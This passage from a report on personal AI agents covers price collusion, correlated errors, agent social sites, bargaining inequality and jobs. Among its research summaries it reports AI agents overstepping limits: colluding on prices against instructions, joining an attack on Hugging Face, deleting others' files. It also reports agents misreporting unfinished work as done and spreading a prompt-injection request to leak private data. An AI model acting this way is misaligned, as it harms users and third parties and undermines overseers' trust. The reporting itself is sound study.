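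Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that even simple learning programs could discover this strategy by trial and error, including the punishment for price cuts. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) that pairs of GPT-4 agents also reached prices above the competitive level, and that harmless-looking changes to their instructions affected how high prices went. The newer Claude agents in Anthropic's 2026 study colluded on prices too, and Hyland-Wood and colleagues write that agents in the study did so despite instructions not to.

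In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations that adopted pricing software. They found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted it.

Buyers' agents could work against this. If millions of them check every price, a shop that cuts its price gains many more customers before its rival reacts, so it has more reason to undercut. But the rival can see the cut just as quickly. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how fast buyers' agents switch shops compared with how fast sellers' agents change prices. None of these experiments tested that.

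Agents have also cooperated in unwanted ways outside markets. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation began interacting through a shared store of software, and most of those active there took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had relaxed some safeguards for the test. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that there is no evidence that any agent tried to report what the others were doing.

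### Mistakes that do not average out

A large crowd can be more accurate than its members because their errors cancel, but this works only if the errors are sufficiently independent. Suppose N agents each estimate the value of a used sofa. Each estimate has an error with variance σ² (the average squared error), and the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is the sum of N individual variances and N(N − 1) shared terms of size ρσ², divided by N². This simplifies to

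σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N].

The second part shrinks as the number of agents grows, but the first part, ρσ², stays the same. With σ = 1 and a million agents, the standard deviation of the average error is 0.001 if the errors are independent. If ρ is only 0.1, it is about 0.32, the same as for ten independent agents. If a typical agent misjudges the sofa's value by $100, the market would be off by about 10 cents in the first case and $32 in the second.

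Agents that run on the same model share its training and therefore many of its errors. Their users' different instructions and memories may make these errors less correlated, but it is hard to know by how much. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) measured the correlation between different models. The study gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and examined the part of each model's trades not explained by the gap between price and true value. The variance of this part was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging across any number of models could not bring it below 0.010, so a very large group of them would be about as steady as two independent models.

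More capable models were more alike in this respect, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. This weakens the hope that competition between Meta, OpenAI and Google will supply enough variety, although seven models allow only 21 comparisons. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested predictions fixed in advance on leading models, and found that the differences between agents within a single population collapsed in all 72 runs.

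Correlation between agents is useful when their shared judgement is correct. Ross and colleagues simulated a market for one asset and gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random with language models. The more models took part, the more closely the price followed the asset's true value. The researchers then gave every agent the same commentary, which claimed that the value signal was 25% to 30% too high. When only language models were trading, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline.

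The commentary also told the agents to trade on the lower figure, so the experiment tested their obedience as well as their judgement. It used Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a Gemini 2.0 model, all since replaced, and nobody has shown that current models behave the same way. But the formula doesn't depend on the model. If a billion Muses ran on one model and it misread a rumour about a bank or a food recall, very many of them could act on the error within minutes. Meta could correct them all at once, but only after it noticed the error.

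### Moltbook and other agent societies

The largest gathering of agents so far is Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site that launched in late January 2026. Only agents are supposed to post and vote, while people watch. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw and worked as personal assistants the rest of the time. The site reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026). *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) records a later homepage count of more than 2.8 million agents and 12 million comments.

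The security firm Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners behind the first 1.5 million accounts. Owners could also tell their agents what to write, so a post may reflect the owner's sense of humour more than the agent's own behaviour.

Researchers disagree about whether the agents were socialising. In *MoltNet* (2026), Feng, Huang and colleagues followed 148,000 of them for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards, adopted each community's norms and enforced them on others. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found little sustained exchange and suggests that the site may be "a thin simulacrum" of human behaviour online. Both could be true, since agents can copy a community's style without holding a conversation. Attention was also extremely unequal, with the top 10% of posts receiving 96.64% of the upvotes, according to research cited in *The Rise of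 AI Agent Communities* (2026). These findings describe the models of early 2026, on a site where agents had little to gain or lose.

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a live internal platform with more than 100 always-on agents. Each acted for a person and could send messages, trade and spend money. The researchers sent one agent a message asking it to disclose private data and pass the request on. All six agents in the test group received the message and complied, and it kept circulating for more than twelve minutes. In another test, the researchers got one agent to post a false accusation against a second, and 42 agents added 299 comments, some with invented evidence. A few agents had adopted more cautious habits, which limited how far attacks spread. The agents used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-class models, which OpenAI has since replaced.

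Such a message spreads like an epidemic, growing if each infected agent infects more than one other on average and dying out if it infects fewer. If an infected agent contacts 20 others and 4% of them comply, each infection causes 0.8 new ones on average and the outbreak fades. At 6%, each causes 1.2 and it grows. A slightly more resistant model, or a limit on how many strangers an agent may contact, could therefore stop an outbreak. Developers control the model, and whoever runs the network can set the limit.

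The choice of model also seems to shape what kind of society agents form. In a simulation called Emergence World, the company Emergence AI ran virtual towns of ten agents each for up to 15 days, with laws but no enforcement. According to a summary by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, outcomes ranged from stable government by discussion to the death of every agent. A town of Grok 4.1 Fast agents turned violent and lost all ten within four days. The GPT-5-mini agents also all died, but with little violence. Emergence AI ran each town only once, so chance may explain some of the differences.

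Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the town with a newer Grok model and ran it 79 times. Results varied widely under identical rules. In one of their studies, a single character whose instructions called for "physical confrontations" committed 90% of the crimes, so the instructions may have contributed as much to the violence as the model did.

In their last study, the researchers divided the agents among three organisations, one of which ran the system that checked everyone's actions. When this host was honest, there were no crimes. When the researchers made it cheat, it let through 71 crimes by its own agents, rejected all 42 complaints against them and upheld all 55 of its false reports against innocent agents. A record that every organisation checks for itself performed better, but the researchers designed that alternative. The harm is also unsurprising, since the host was programmed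 to cheat. The agents' response is more informative. They could have proposed expelling the cheating organisation's agents, but none did, and they filed more complaints with the host on the second day than on the first.

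## Do people with better agents gain at others' expense?

When two agents haggle over a price, the person with the better agent usually gets a better deal at the other person's expense. In Anthropic's test with its own staff, the difference was roughly $2.50 on items with a median price of $12, and people rated the weaker agent's deals as equally fair. But much of a personal agent's work isn't haggling. An agent that fills in a tax form well takes nothing from other people, and someone who has never had help with such a form may gain a lot from even a mediocre agent.

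### Having an agent, a better one or more of them

In *Agentic Inequality* (2025), Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues distinguish between inequalities in the availability, quality and quantity of agents. Availability means being able to use an agent at all, which depends on language, digital skills and local rules as well as price. Muse, for instance, has not yet launched in most countries. Quality covers reasoning, speed, reliability, temperament and which outside services an agent can reach. For example, an agent that cannot log in to its user's bank can only give advice about the user's money.

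The number of agents a person has matters most when many people want the same scarce thing. Suppose 1,000 people each send one agent to enter a draw for 100 concert tickets, with a limit of one ticket per person. Everyone has a one in ten chance. If one fan secretly enters through 20 agents, that fan's chance rises to nearly 90%, while everyone else's barely falls. If all 1,000 people do the same, everyone's chance is back to one in ten, and each person has paid for 20 agents. On tasks such as research, extra agents add less when they are all alike, because they tend to produce the same ideas.

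Sharp and colleagues argue that agents differ from earlier technologies because they compete directly with one another. A better bargaining agent might let a car dealer make buyers pay more, which a faster laptop did not do by itself.

### Bargaining over one item

Suppose a buyer values an item at $100 and the seller values it at $60. Any price in between leaves both better off, and the sale creates a gain of $40 for them to divide. If the seller's share of this gain is β, the price in dollars is 60 + 40β. With an even split, β is 0.5 and the price is $80. If the seller gets a stronger agent that raises β to 0.65, the price rises to $86, and the buyer loses the $6 that the seller gains.

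If the buyer then makes an equal upgrade, the price returns to $80. Suppose each upgrade costs $2 per deal. Upgrading is worth $6 to either side, whatever the other does, so both will upgrade. Each ends up $2 worse off than if neither had upgraded, and the companies that supply the agents collect the combined $4.

Even at $86, the buyer is $14 better off than without the item. A weak agent can cost her part of the gain, but it can't make her worse off unless it pays more than the item is worth to her.

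### Anthropic's office market

Project Deal, the office market in which Claude agents traded employees' belongings, is the closest thing to a field test. Anthropic gave each participant $100 to spend and ran four versions of the market at once. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Participants exchanged real goods based on the deals from one of the all-Opus versions, so nobody lost money by having a weaker agent.

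For the same item, sellers with Opus agents got $2.68 more on average than sellers with Haiku agents, and buyers with Opus agents paid $2.45 less. Opus sold one broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. Some of the price difference may come from Opus finding better opportunities rather than bargaining harder.

Participants did not seem to notice. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as the balanced middle, they rated deals 4.05 on average for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants could compare all four sets of results, whereas an ordinary user sees only one. Price may also matter less to people than getting something they want,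 and one participant's agent bought a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

### Simulated deals

In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu, Sun and colleagues had nine models haggle over electronics, vehicles and property, with no human users. Weaker models paid 1% to 2% more when they bought from DeepSeek-R1, a strong model at the time, than DeepSeek-R1 itself paid. When they sold to it, they earned 7% to 14% less. Agents also bargained less hard when they had more to spend, so an agent may overpay if it can see that its owner has a large bank balance. The smallest model exceeded its budget in nearly 12% of cases, so a weak agent can leave its user worse off than if it had made no deal.

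Newer tests suggest that the stronger model doesn't always get the better deal. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases, and the strongest group never did. Stronger models also created more value for the two sides together. But how the two sides split that value depended more on which company had made the model than on how strong it was. Alibaba's flagship Qwen model, though highly capable, kept only 27% of the value when it sold to other companies' models. Replacing GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini as the buyer reduced the buyer's share only from 37.9% to 35.2%, a difference of about $1 in the example above.

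*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, compared more than 30 models in over 5,000 games. More capable models increased the combined gain and also took more from weaker opponents. However, giving a model more time to reason did not reliably improve its bargaining, so a paid plan that only adds computing time may not help much. A 2026 Princeton thesis from the same project, also titled *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, reports early signs that strong agents can keep or even increase their advantage when more than two agents bargain.

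### The user's own skill and attention

Two people whose agents use the same model can still get unequal results. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for agents that would haggle over a used Toyota. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could pay a dealer $22,000, so there was $4,000 to divide. Participants earned a bonus that rose with their agents' share, about $2 for an even split. *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a summary by eLLMo, a company that sells simulated customers, reports that 299 people took part and another 304 haggled for themselves as a comparison.

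The agents' results varied at least as much as the results of people who bargained for themselves. According to eLLMo, who had written the instructions accounted for about 73% of the variation in how agents split the gain. Only about 14% of the agents' deals were even splits, compared with 35% of deals between people. Imas and colleagues call the skill of instructing an agent "machine fluency". They found that using a better model made little difference.

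In Project Deal, by contrast, the model mattered and telling it to bargain aggressively had no clear effect. The difference may come from how people gave their instructions. Claude interviewed Anthropic's employees for less than ten minutes about what they wanted, while participants in the Toyota study had to write a strategy themselves. If so, providers could reduce this inequality by having their agents ask good questions.

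Aggression can also backfire. Jared Curhan, who studies negotiation at MIT, told MIT Sloan that agents with warm instructions generally did better than ruthless ones, which more often ended up with no deal. In the example above, a seller makes $32 by selling at $92 and $20 by selling at $80. If a polite agent would always sell at $80, a ruthless one that insists on $92 earns less on average once more than 37.5% of buyers walk away.

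Having time to supervise an agent may be another advantage. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations. In some, a language model played a user who stayed in touch with the agent. The side with such a user earned 13.7% more on average. The gains came from haggling over prices and pay, with no significant gain in two games where both sides could benefit by trading things they valued differently. Agents with an involved user also misinformed or pressured the other side about twice as often. Someone working a night shift would find it harder to supervise an agent this way than someone at a desk with a phone nearby.

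### Tax forms and refunds

An agent can help its user with a tax form without making other users worse off. If it finds a $600 credit that the law allows, its user gets $600 and the neighbour's tax bill stays the same. The government pays for the credit, as the law intends. Once an agent has filled in the form correctly, a better agent can't improve the result, so the inequality that matters is between people who have a competent agent and people who don't. Haggling has no such limit, because an agent's advantage depends on how good the other side's agent is.

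A better agent may or may not get its user a larger refund. If a shop's price-match policy entitles a customer to $300, any competent agent should get the same $300. But a dispute with a utility company may have no fixed amount. In one test from *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), an agent offered to settle such a dispute for $165 and, in the same message, revealed that its client would accept $145. The two sides settled at $145. A more discreet agent might have won the client another $20 at the company's expense.

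Bargaining can also create value, and current agents miss some of it. In *Mind or Message?* (2026), 160 pairs of agents reached agreement 96% of the time, but the average deal wasted about a fifth of the value available to the two sides combined. Both sides wanted the same outcome on one issue, yet they failed to choose it in 77% of their deals. Two better agents could have made both users better off. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played three-player bargaining games. Groups gained most when they could hand the bargaining over to an AI, although participants preferred an AI that only advised them.

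### Free and paid agents

Meta expects most people to stay on Muse's free tier, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* (2026). The free allowance is probably enough for ordinary errands, so paying for more should matter mostly to people who give their agents a lot of work. OpenAI has offered Dots only to paying subscribers, which excludes people who can't afford a subscription. Users who host their own agents and know how to switch models can choose a stronger one for a single negotiation.

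If a $20 monthly plan improved an agent as much as Opus improved on Haiku, it would pay for itself with about eight deals a month like those in Project Deal. Few people haggle that often, but 2% off a $20,000 car is $400, and a buyer could subscribe only for the month she buys the car. At these prices, paid plans are unlikely to create a large gap between most households in rich countries.

The gap between households and firms could be larger. An agent that earned an extra $100 on each car would be worth up to $100,000 a year to a dealer that sells 1,000 cars a year. No buyer would pay close to that for one purchase. Zuckerberg's plan to auction extra computing power would favour whoever has the most at stake, which in a car sale is usually the dealer.

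For now, most shops charge everyone the same price, so even an excellent agent can't negotiate a lower one. Unequal bargaining therefore matters mainly for second-hand goods, cars, rents, pay and business contracts. If agents make haggling almost effortless, more shops may negotiate their prices.

### People who could never afford a lawyer

Cheap agents could bring expert help to people who have never had any, such as the many tenants who can't afford to hire a trained negotiator to discuss their rent. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5, a model now more than a year old, matched or beat trained business-school students at negotiating.

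The need is greatest in law. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in *The Justice Gap* (2022) that low-income Americans got too little or no legal help with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. The Pew Charitable Trusts reported in 2020 that, where data existed, more than 70% of debt collection lawsuits ended in a default judgment, usually because the defendant did not respond. An agent that notices the summons and helps its user reply on time could change the result, even if the debt collector has a much better agent.

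In the bargaining example, a buyer who haggles badly might pay $92 on her own, $86 with a free agent and $80 with an expensive one. The free agent saves her $6, but she still pays more than a richer neighbour who can afford the expensive one. Sellers may also upgrade their own agents in response, which would reduce her saving.

Bargaining between people is already unequal. In a 1995 study, Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman sent testers with the same bargaining script to Chicago car dealers, who quoted white men lower prices than they quoted women and Black men. An agent does not have to reveal its user's sex or race. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) treats as an open question whether inequality between agents is more troubling than the inequality people already face.

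Access to an agent may not be enough for everyone to benefit. When Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser, owners whose businesses had been doing well improved their results, while those who had been struggling did worse. Sharp and colleagues add that people with few alternatives will probably depend more on their agents, so mistakes and interruptions will hurt them more.

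One idea is "universal basic agency", under which everyone would be entitled to an agent of sufficient quality, even if others had better ones. This would help most with tasks where a competent agent is enough, such as filling in forms and responding to lawsuits that would otherwise go unanswered. Some researchers suggest that agents should haggle only with others of similar ability. But a car dealer with a better agent would have no reason to agree to that, and someone would have to grade the agents.

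## What would such agents do to jobs?

AI agents could reduce employment in some kinds of work and increase it in others, depending on how much more people buy when prices fall and whether the work still needs a person. In several countries, employers are hiring fewer young people for office jobs that AI could do. Total employment has held up, though, and economists disagree about how much of the decline in hiring is due to AI. Personal agents are too new to have affected these figures much.

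### Who gains from the time an agent saves

The same AI model could benefit different people depending on how it is used. An accounting firm might run an agent instead of hiring a bookkeeper. A bookkeeper might direct an agent herself and check its entries. Or she might leave the firm, open a bakery and run it alone, with agents handling the invoices, advertising and customer mail.

Suppose an agent cuts the time a bookkeeper needs for a client's monthly accounts from eight hours to four. If her employer owns the agent, the employer decides what happens to the four hours saved. It can give her a second client for the same salary, or employ half as many bookkeepers. If she is self-employed and owns the agent, she can take on a second client and keep the fee, or work four hours less.

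A bookkeeper's advantage from having an agent lasts until other bookkeepers have agents too and a competitor charges less. Most of the gain then goes to the clients. The agent's provider can also take a share by raising its price, and can raise it further if switching agents would mean losing years of notes about her clients.

### A simple model of employment

Suppose agents multiply each worker's output by g. Suppose also that labour is the only cost and that competition makes prices fall in step with costs, so the price falls to 1/g of what it was. How strongly demand responds to price is its elasticity, ε (epsilon). If ε is constant, customers now buy g^ε times as much. Each worker produces g times as much, so employment changes by a factor of

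g^ε / g = g^(ε−1).

For example, suppose 100 translators use agents that double their output, which halves the price of a page. If ε is 0.5, customers order 41% more pages, which takes only 71 translators. If ε is 1.5, they order 183% more, which takes 141. Demand for tax returns probably responds weakly to price, because a lower price doesn't change how many returns people have to file. Demand for legal advice may respond more strongly, since many people who need it now go without.

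The assumption about prices matters as much as ε. The table shows how employment changes when output per worker doubles but the price falls by less.

| Change in price | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by half (labour is the only cost) | −29% | 0% | +41% |
| Falls by a quarter (labour is half the cost) | −42% | −33% | −23% |
| No change (the firm or the agent's provider keeps the saving) | −50% | −50% | −50% |

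Who keeps the gain therefore affects the number of jobs as well as incomes. If a translation agency has no serious competitors, it can keep its prices the same. Customers then have no reason to order more, and half the translators lose their work.

The model leaves out wages and covers only one occupation, so it misses the work created elsewhere when customers spend what they save on translation. More importantly, it assumes that every page still needs some human work. If agents do nine-tenths of the job and translators only check the result, g is 10, and at an ε of 1.5 there would be work for more than three times as many translators. If agents then take over the checking too, there is no work left for translators, however many pages customers order. So growing employment in an occupation doesn't show that its jobs are safe.

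The French Treasury paper *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) considers both the work AI replaces and the demand created by higher productivity, and concludes that the net effect is still uncertain. It adds that agents able to carry out a series of tasks on their own could substantially change this assessment.

### Fewer jobs for beginners

Economists often look for AI's effects by rating how much of each occupation's work a language model could do, then comparing employment in the more and less exposed occupations. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) does this with records from ADP, a payroll processing company. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month.

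They found no widespread job losses. Employment at these firms rose by about 6% after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of jobs. But among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. It comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and experienced workers show no comparable gap.

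The researchers also used Anthropic's data on how people use Claude, which separates requests to do a task from requests for help with one. The declines came mostly in occupations where people hand tasks over to the AI, which is roughly like an agent replacing a bookkeeper. Employment was flat or rising where people mainly use the AI to help with their own work, which is more like a bookkeeper directing an agent.

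Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the divergence. Some of it began before ChatGPT's release, it shrinks once they take education into account, and national surveys show less of it. Iscenko and Millet (2026) called the diagnosis in an earlier version of the study flawed. A US Census Bureau working paper, *You're (not) Hired*, found a similar pattern in government records. In the most exposed combinations of industry and state, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% over ten quarters. But hiring dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release, when ChatGPT could do little office work unaided, so AI was probably not the only cause.

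Remote work is another possible explanation. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, studied 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They point out that many of the jobs AI could do can also be done from home. When they separated the two influences, the effect of AI largely disappeared, according to HRD's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs*. Firms may be reluctant to hire beginners whom they would have to train over video calls. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find a gap after allowing for remote work, so the question remains unresolved.

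The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US estimate that the United States is missing 1.5 million white-collar jobs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that there are about 31.9 million such jobs, compared with 33.4 million if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. The estimate depends on that trend, which might have slowed even without AI. The number of white-collar jobs has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say that employers never hired the missing workers, and they name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes besides AI. The entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its recent average in industries that use AI widely, but barely changed in the economy as a whole.

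*Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, combined official French records of hires and departures with a survey of how firms use AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports that by March 2026 permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 had fallen by 28% in the most exposed occupations since ChatGPT's release, compared with 7.5% in the least exposed. The exposed occupations now hire about 75,000 fewer young people a year. But departures also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed, and firms that use AI intensively showed no significant difference in total employment. Hiring can fall without a loss of jobs because a firm that usually replaces 20 leavers a year needs only 15 hires to stay the same size if 15 people leave. People looking for their first job still have fewer openings.

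The Canadian evidence is more reassuring. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), a Statistics Canada study, found that employment generally grew from November 2022 to December 2025 in both more and less exposed occupations. A newer study by the agency found little evidence that AI is behind the decline in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). Hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. According to Signal49 Research's *AI on the Horizon*, almost 90% of Canadian firms that adopted AI reported no change in employment. However, the Bank of Canada found that unemployed people have had more trouble finding work in highly exposed occupations, although workers there have not lost or left their jobs more often than others.

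Call centres are likely to lose jobs early, because many companies already use AI to answer customers. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that global call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who moved on went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. In the Philippines, however, the industry association says that the country's contact centre and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025.

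Nearly all of this evidence concerns AI in general rather than agents. The ADP data ended before Meta and OpenAI launched Muse and Dots. The main exposure ratings in the Stanford study date from the time of GPT-4, a model that mostly answered questions, so they may not identify the jobs most at risk from software that can work alone for hours.

### More code, but not much more software

Software developers were among the first to use agents heavily, so their experience may suggest what will happen in other jobs. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. In this case, the employer immediately used the saved time to get more work done by raising its target.

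According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. Writing code is only one step towards a finished program, since somebody also has to decide what to build, review the code and fix whatever breaks.

In the employment model, output means finished products, so g would be about 1.3 here instead of 2.8. Employment would then fall by 12% instead of 40% at an ε of 0.5, and rise by 14% instead of 67% at an ε of 1.5. The steps that agents do not speed up therefore limit both job losses and job gains. The download figures also suggest that people did not want much more of the software that developers release to the public. They do not cover the large amount of software that companies write for their own use.

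### Travel agents, brokers and advertisers

Personal agents compete most directly with people whose job is to find things and arrange deals for others. Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to spread first in markets where people already pay human agents, such as estate agents, headhunters and financial advisers, or use large matching platforms such as Airbnb. Someone might buy a home once in ten years, while an estate agent handles sales regularly and knows what can go wrong. An AI agent could give the buyer some of that experience by drawing on records of millions of sales, and it could read every listing without getting tired.

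Suppose a booking website charges a hotel 15% of a $300 room, or $45, while the provider of a personal agent that books directly with the hotel charges 2%, or $6. Using the agent leaves $39 for the hotel and the guest to share, but the booking site loses its fee and can employ fewer people. If most guests use the same company's agent, that company could raise its fee towards $45. The booking site's staff would still lose their jobs, and the hotel and the guest would gain little.

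Earlier technology affected two such occupations very differently. The number of travel agents in the United States fell by more than a third after 2000, as people started booking online and airlines stopped paying commissions. Estate agents survived websites such as Zillow, which let buyers search listings, and the National Association of Realtors still had about 1.5 million members in 2024. Finding a house is only part of an estate agent's work. Sellers also want someone to show the house, calm a nervous buyer and keep the sale from collapsing. An AI agent could take over some of the negotiation and paperwork, but it can't physically show the house.

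If agents ignore advertisements, as Battelle expects, companies will need fewer people to design and place ads, and newspapers and other websites will lose income that pays their staff. But sellers will still compete for customers, so some of the advertising money will probably go to people who adapt product pages to agents' habits, such as their strong preference for anything labelled "Overall Pick".

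### When both sides of a job application use agents

Employers already complain of too many applications, and agents could send hundreds more for each person looking for work. Employers would also learn less from each application. When a good cover letter took an evening to write, it showed that the applicant could write and wanted this particular job. An employer can't infer either from a letter that an agent wrote in seconds.

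Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied this loss on a freelancing website in *Making Talk Cheap* (2025). Before language models, workers who tailored their proposals to a job were more likely to do it well, and employers favoured them. Afterwards, employers could learn much less about a worker from the quality of a proposal. Galdin and Silbert estimated that without this signal employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

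Applicants can still benefit from help. In an experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers on an online labour market, Emma Wiles and colleagues gave some of them an automatic tool that improved their writing. Employers hired those people 8% more often and were no less satisfied with them. But part of that advantage probably came from being hired in place of other applicants, and it would shrink if everyone had the same help. On the employers' side, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research by Wiles and John Horton in which AI led employers to post more jobs, with less intention of filling them.

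Employers can use agents to interview applicants as well as to sort their letters. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants, mostly for customer service jobs in the Philippines, to an AI or a human interviewer. Human recruiters made the final decision in both cases. Applicants interviewed by the AI got 12% more job offers, and more of them were still in the job a month later. An interview also takes the applicant time, so it restores some of the information that letters have lost, unless the applicant uses an agent for the interview too.

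Another remedy is to ration applications. Economists looking for academic jobs can send a special signal of interest to at most two employers through their professional association. A hiring website could give every applicant a few such signals a month, and employers would take them seriously because they are scarce. Without something like this, many employers may fall back on personal referrals and degrees from famous universities.

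That would be hardest on young people, who have little else to show employers. Some of the fall in youth hiring might even come from AI's effect on job applications rather than on the work itself. Studies of occupational exposure are not designed to test this.

### Zuckerberg's forecast

In the essay Meta published in August, Mark Zuckerberg predicts much greater economic growth and "more employment over time rather than less". He reasons that agents will let people try ideas without raising money or building large teams, so there will be many more businesses. He also expects superintelligence to contribute more through invention than through automation.

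Small teams are a weak reason to expect more employment. If agents let two people run a business that used to need ten, employment stays level only if the number of businesses grows fivefold. In software, releases have risen only 30% so far, with no matching rise in downloads. New owners may also find it hard to make a living, because competitors with the same agents are likely to soon copy any successful app they build with agents.

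Zuckerberg's forecast has better support in evidence from firms that adopted earlier kinds of AI. Aghion, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand*, found that French firms increased both sales and employment after adopting AI. These firms may have taken some of those sales from firms without AI, so total employment may not have grown as much. Employment grew with some uses of AI, such as computer security, but fell with others, such as administrative processes, which are closer to what a personal agent does.

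Even if the forecast is right in the long run, the new jobs may not go to the people who lose the old ones. *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the United States could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. But about 11 million workers may have to change occupation, and only about one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining. Much of the growth would be in healthcare, construction and management, while office support would shrink.

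### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that once AI can do most work, companies and governments will have little reason to invest in ordinary people. They expect people to become poorer and less powerful unless something changes. The title refers to the resource curse, in which a government funded by oil neglects its citizens because it does not depend on taxing their work.

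They expect automation to start with the most junior employees and move up. In their example, an AI system costs $10,000 a year and works 20% faster and 10% better than any junior employee. At first, a company that buys the system only stops hiring beginners, which saves money without dismissals. As the systems improve, a recession or a bad quarter gives the company a reason to lay people off, until only the top executives remain. In a few firms, even the executives might be replaced. Companies that refuse to automate lose business to competitors that do.

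Workers have bargaining power partly because they can leave. OpenAI's employees used this power in 2023 to get Sam Altman reinstated. If agents could have done all their work, the directors could have let them leave.

The first step of this forecast fits what has happened since Drago and Laine published it in April 2025. Young people are finding it harder to get hired for jobs exposed to AI, while experienced workers have had no comparable loss. But remote work and higher interest rates could produce much the same pattern, so the pattern is weak evidence for the later steps.

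Those steps depend on whether some work continues to need people. Drago and Laine cite a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages collapse as the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks towards zero. In another version, that share falls sharply and then levels off, and wages drop but later recover. The translators' jobs likewise survived only while someone had to check the pages. For now, firms have good reason to keep people who check, because some agents delete other teams' files or report unfinished work as done. Drago and Laine also accept that regulation, trade unions and customers who prefer dealing with people could slow the process.

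The comparison with oil also has exceptions. Norway earns a great deal from oil and gas and still spends heavily on its citizens' health and education. It was already a stable democracy when it found the oil, so its government had reasons besides tax revenue to look after people. A government's economic dependence on its citizens is only one source of their bargaining power.

Drago and Laine's remedy is AI that follows its individual user and gives everyone some control in the AI economy. This seems similar to Zuckerberg's plan, but having an agent would not be enough. If a company can run its own agent for $10,000 a year, it has little reason to pay a worker much more than that to bring one. To earn more, the worker would need something the company's agent lacks, such as loyal clients, a professional licence or a share in the company. A worker whose agent is a Muse also depends on Meta's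 prices and rules.

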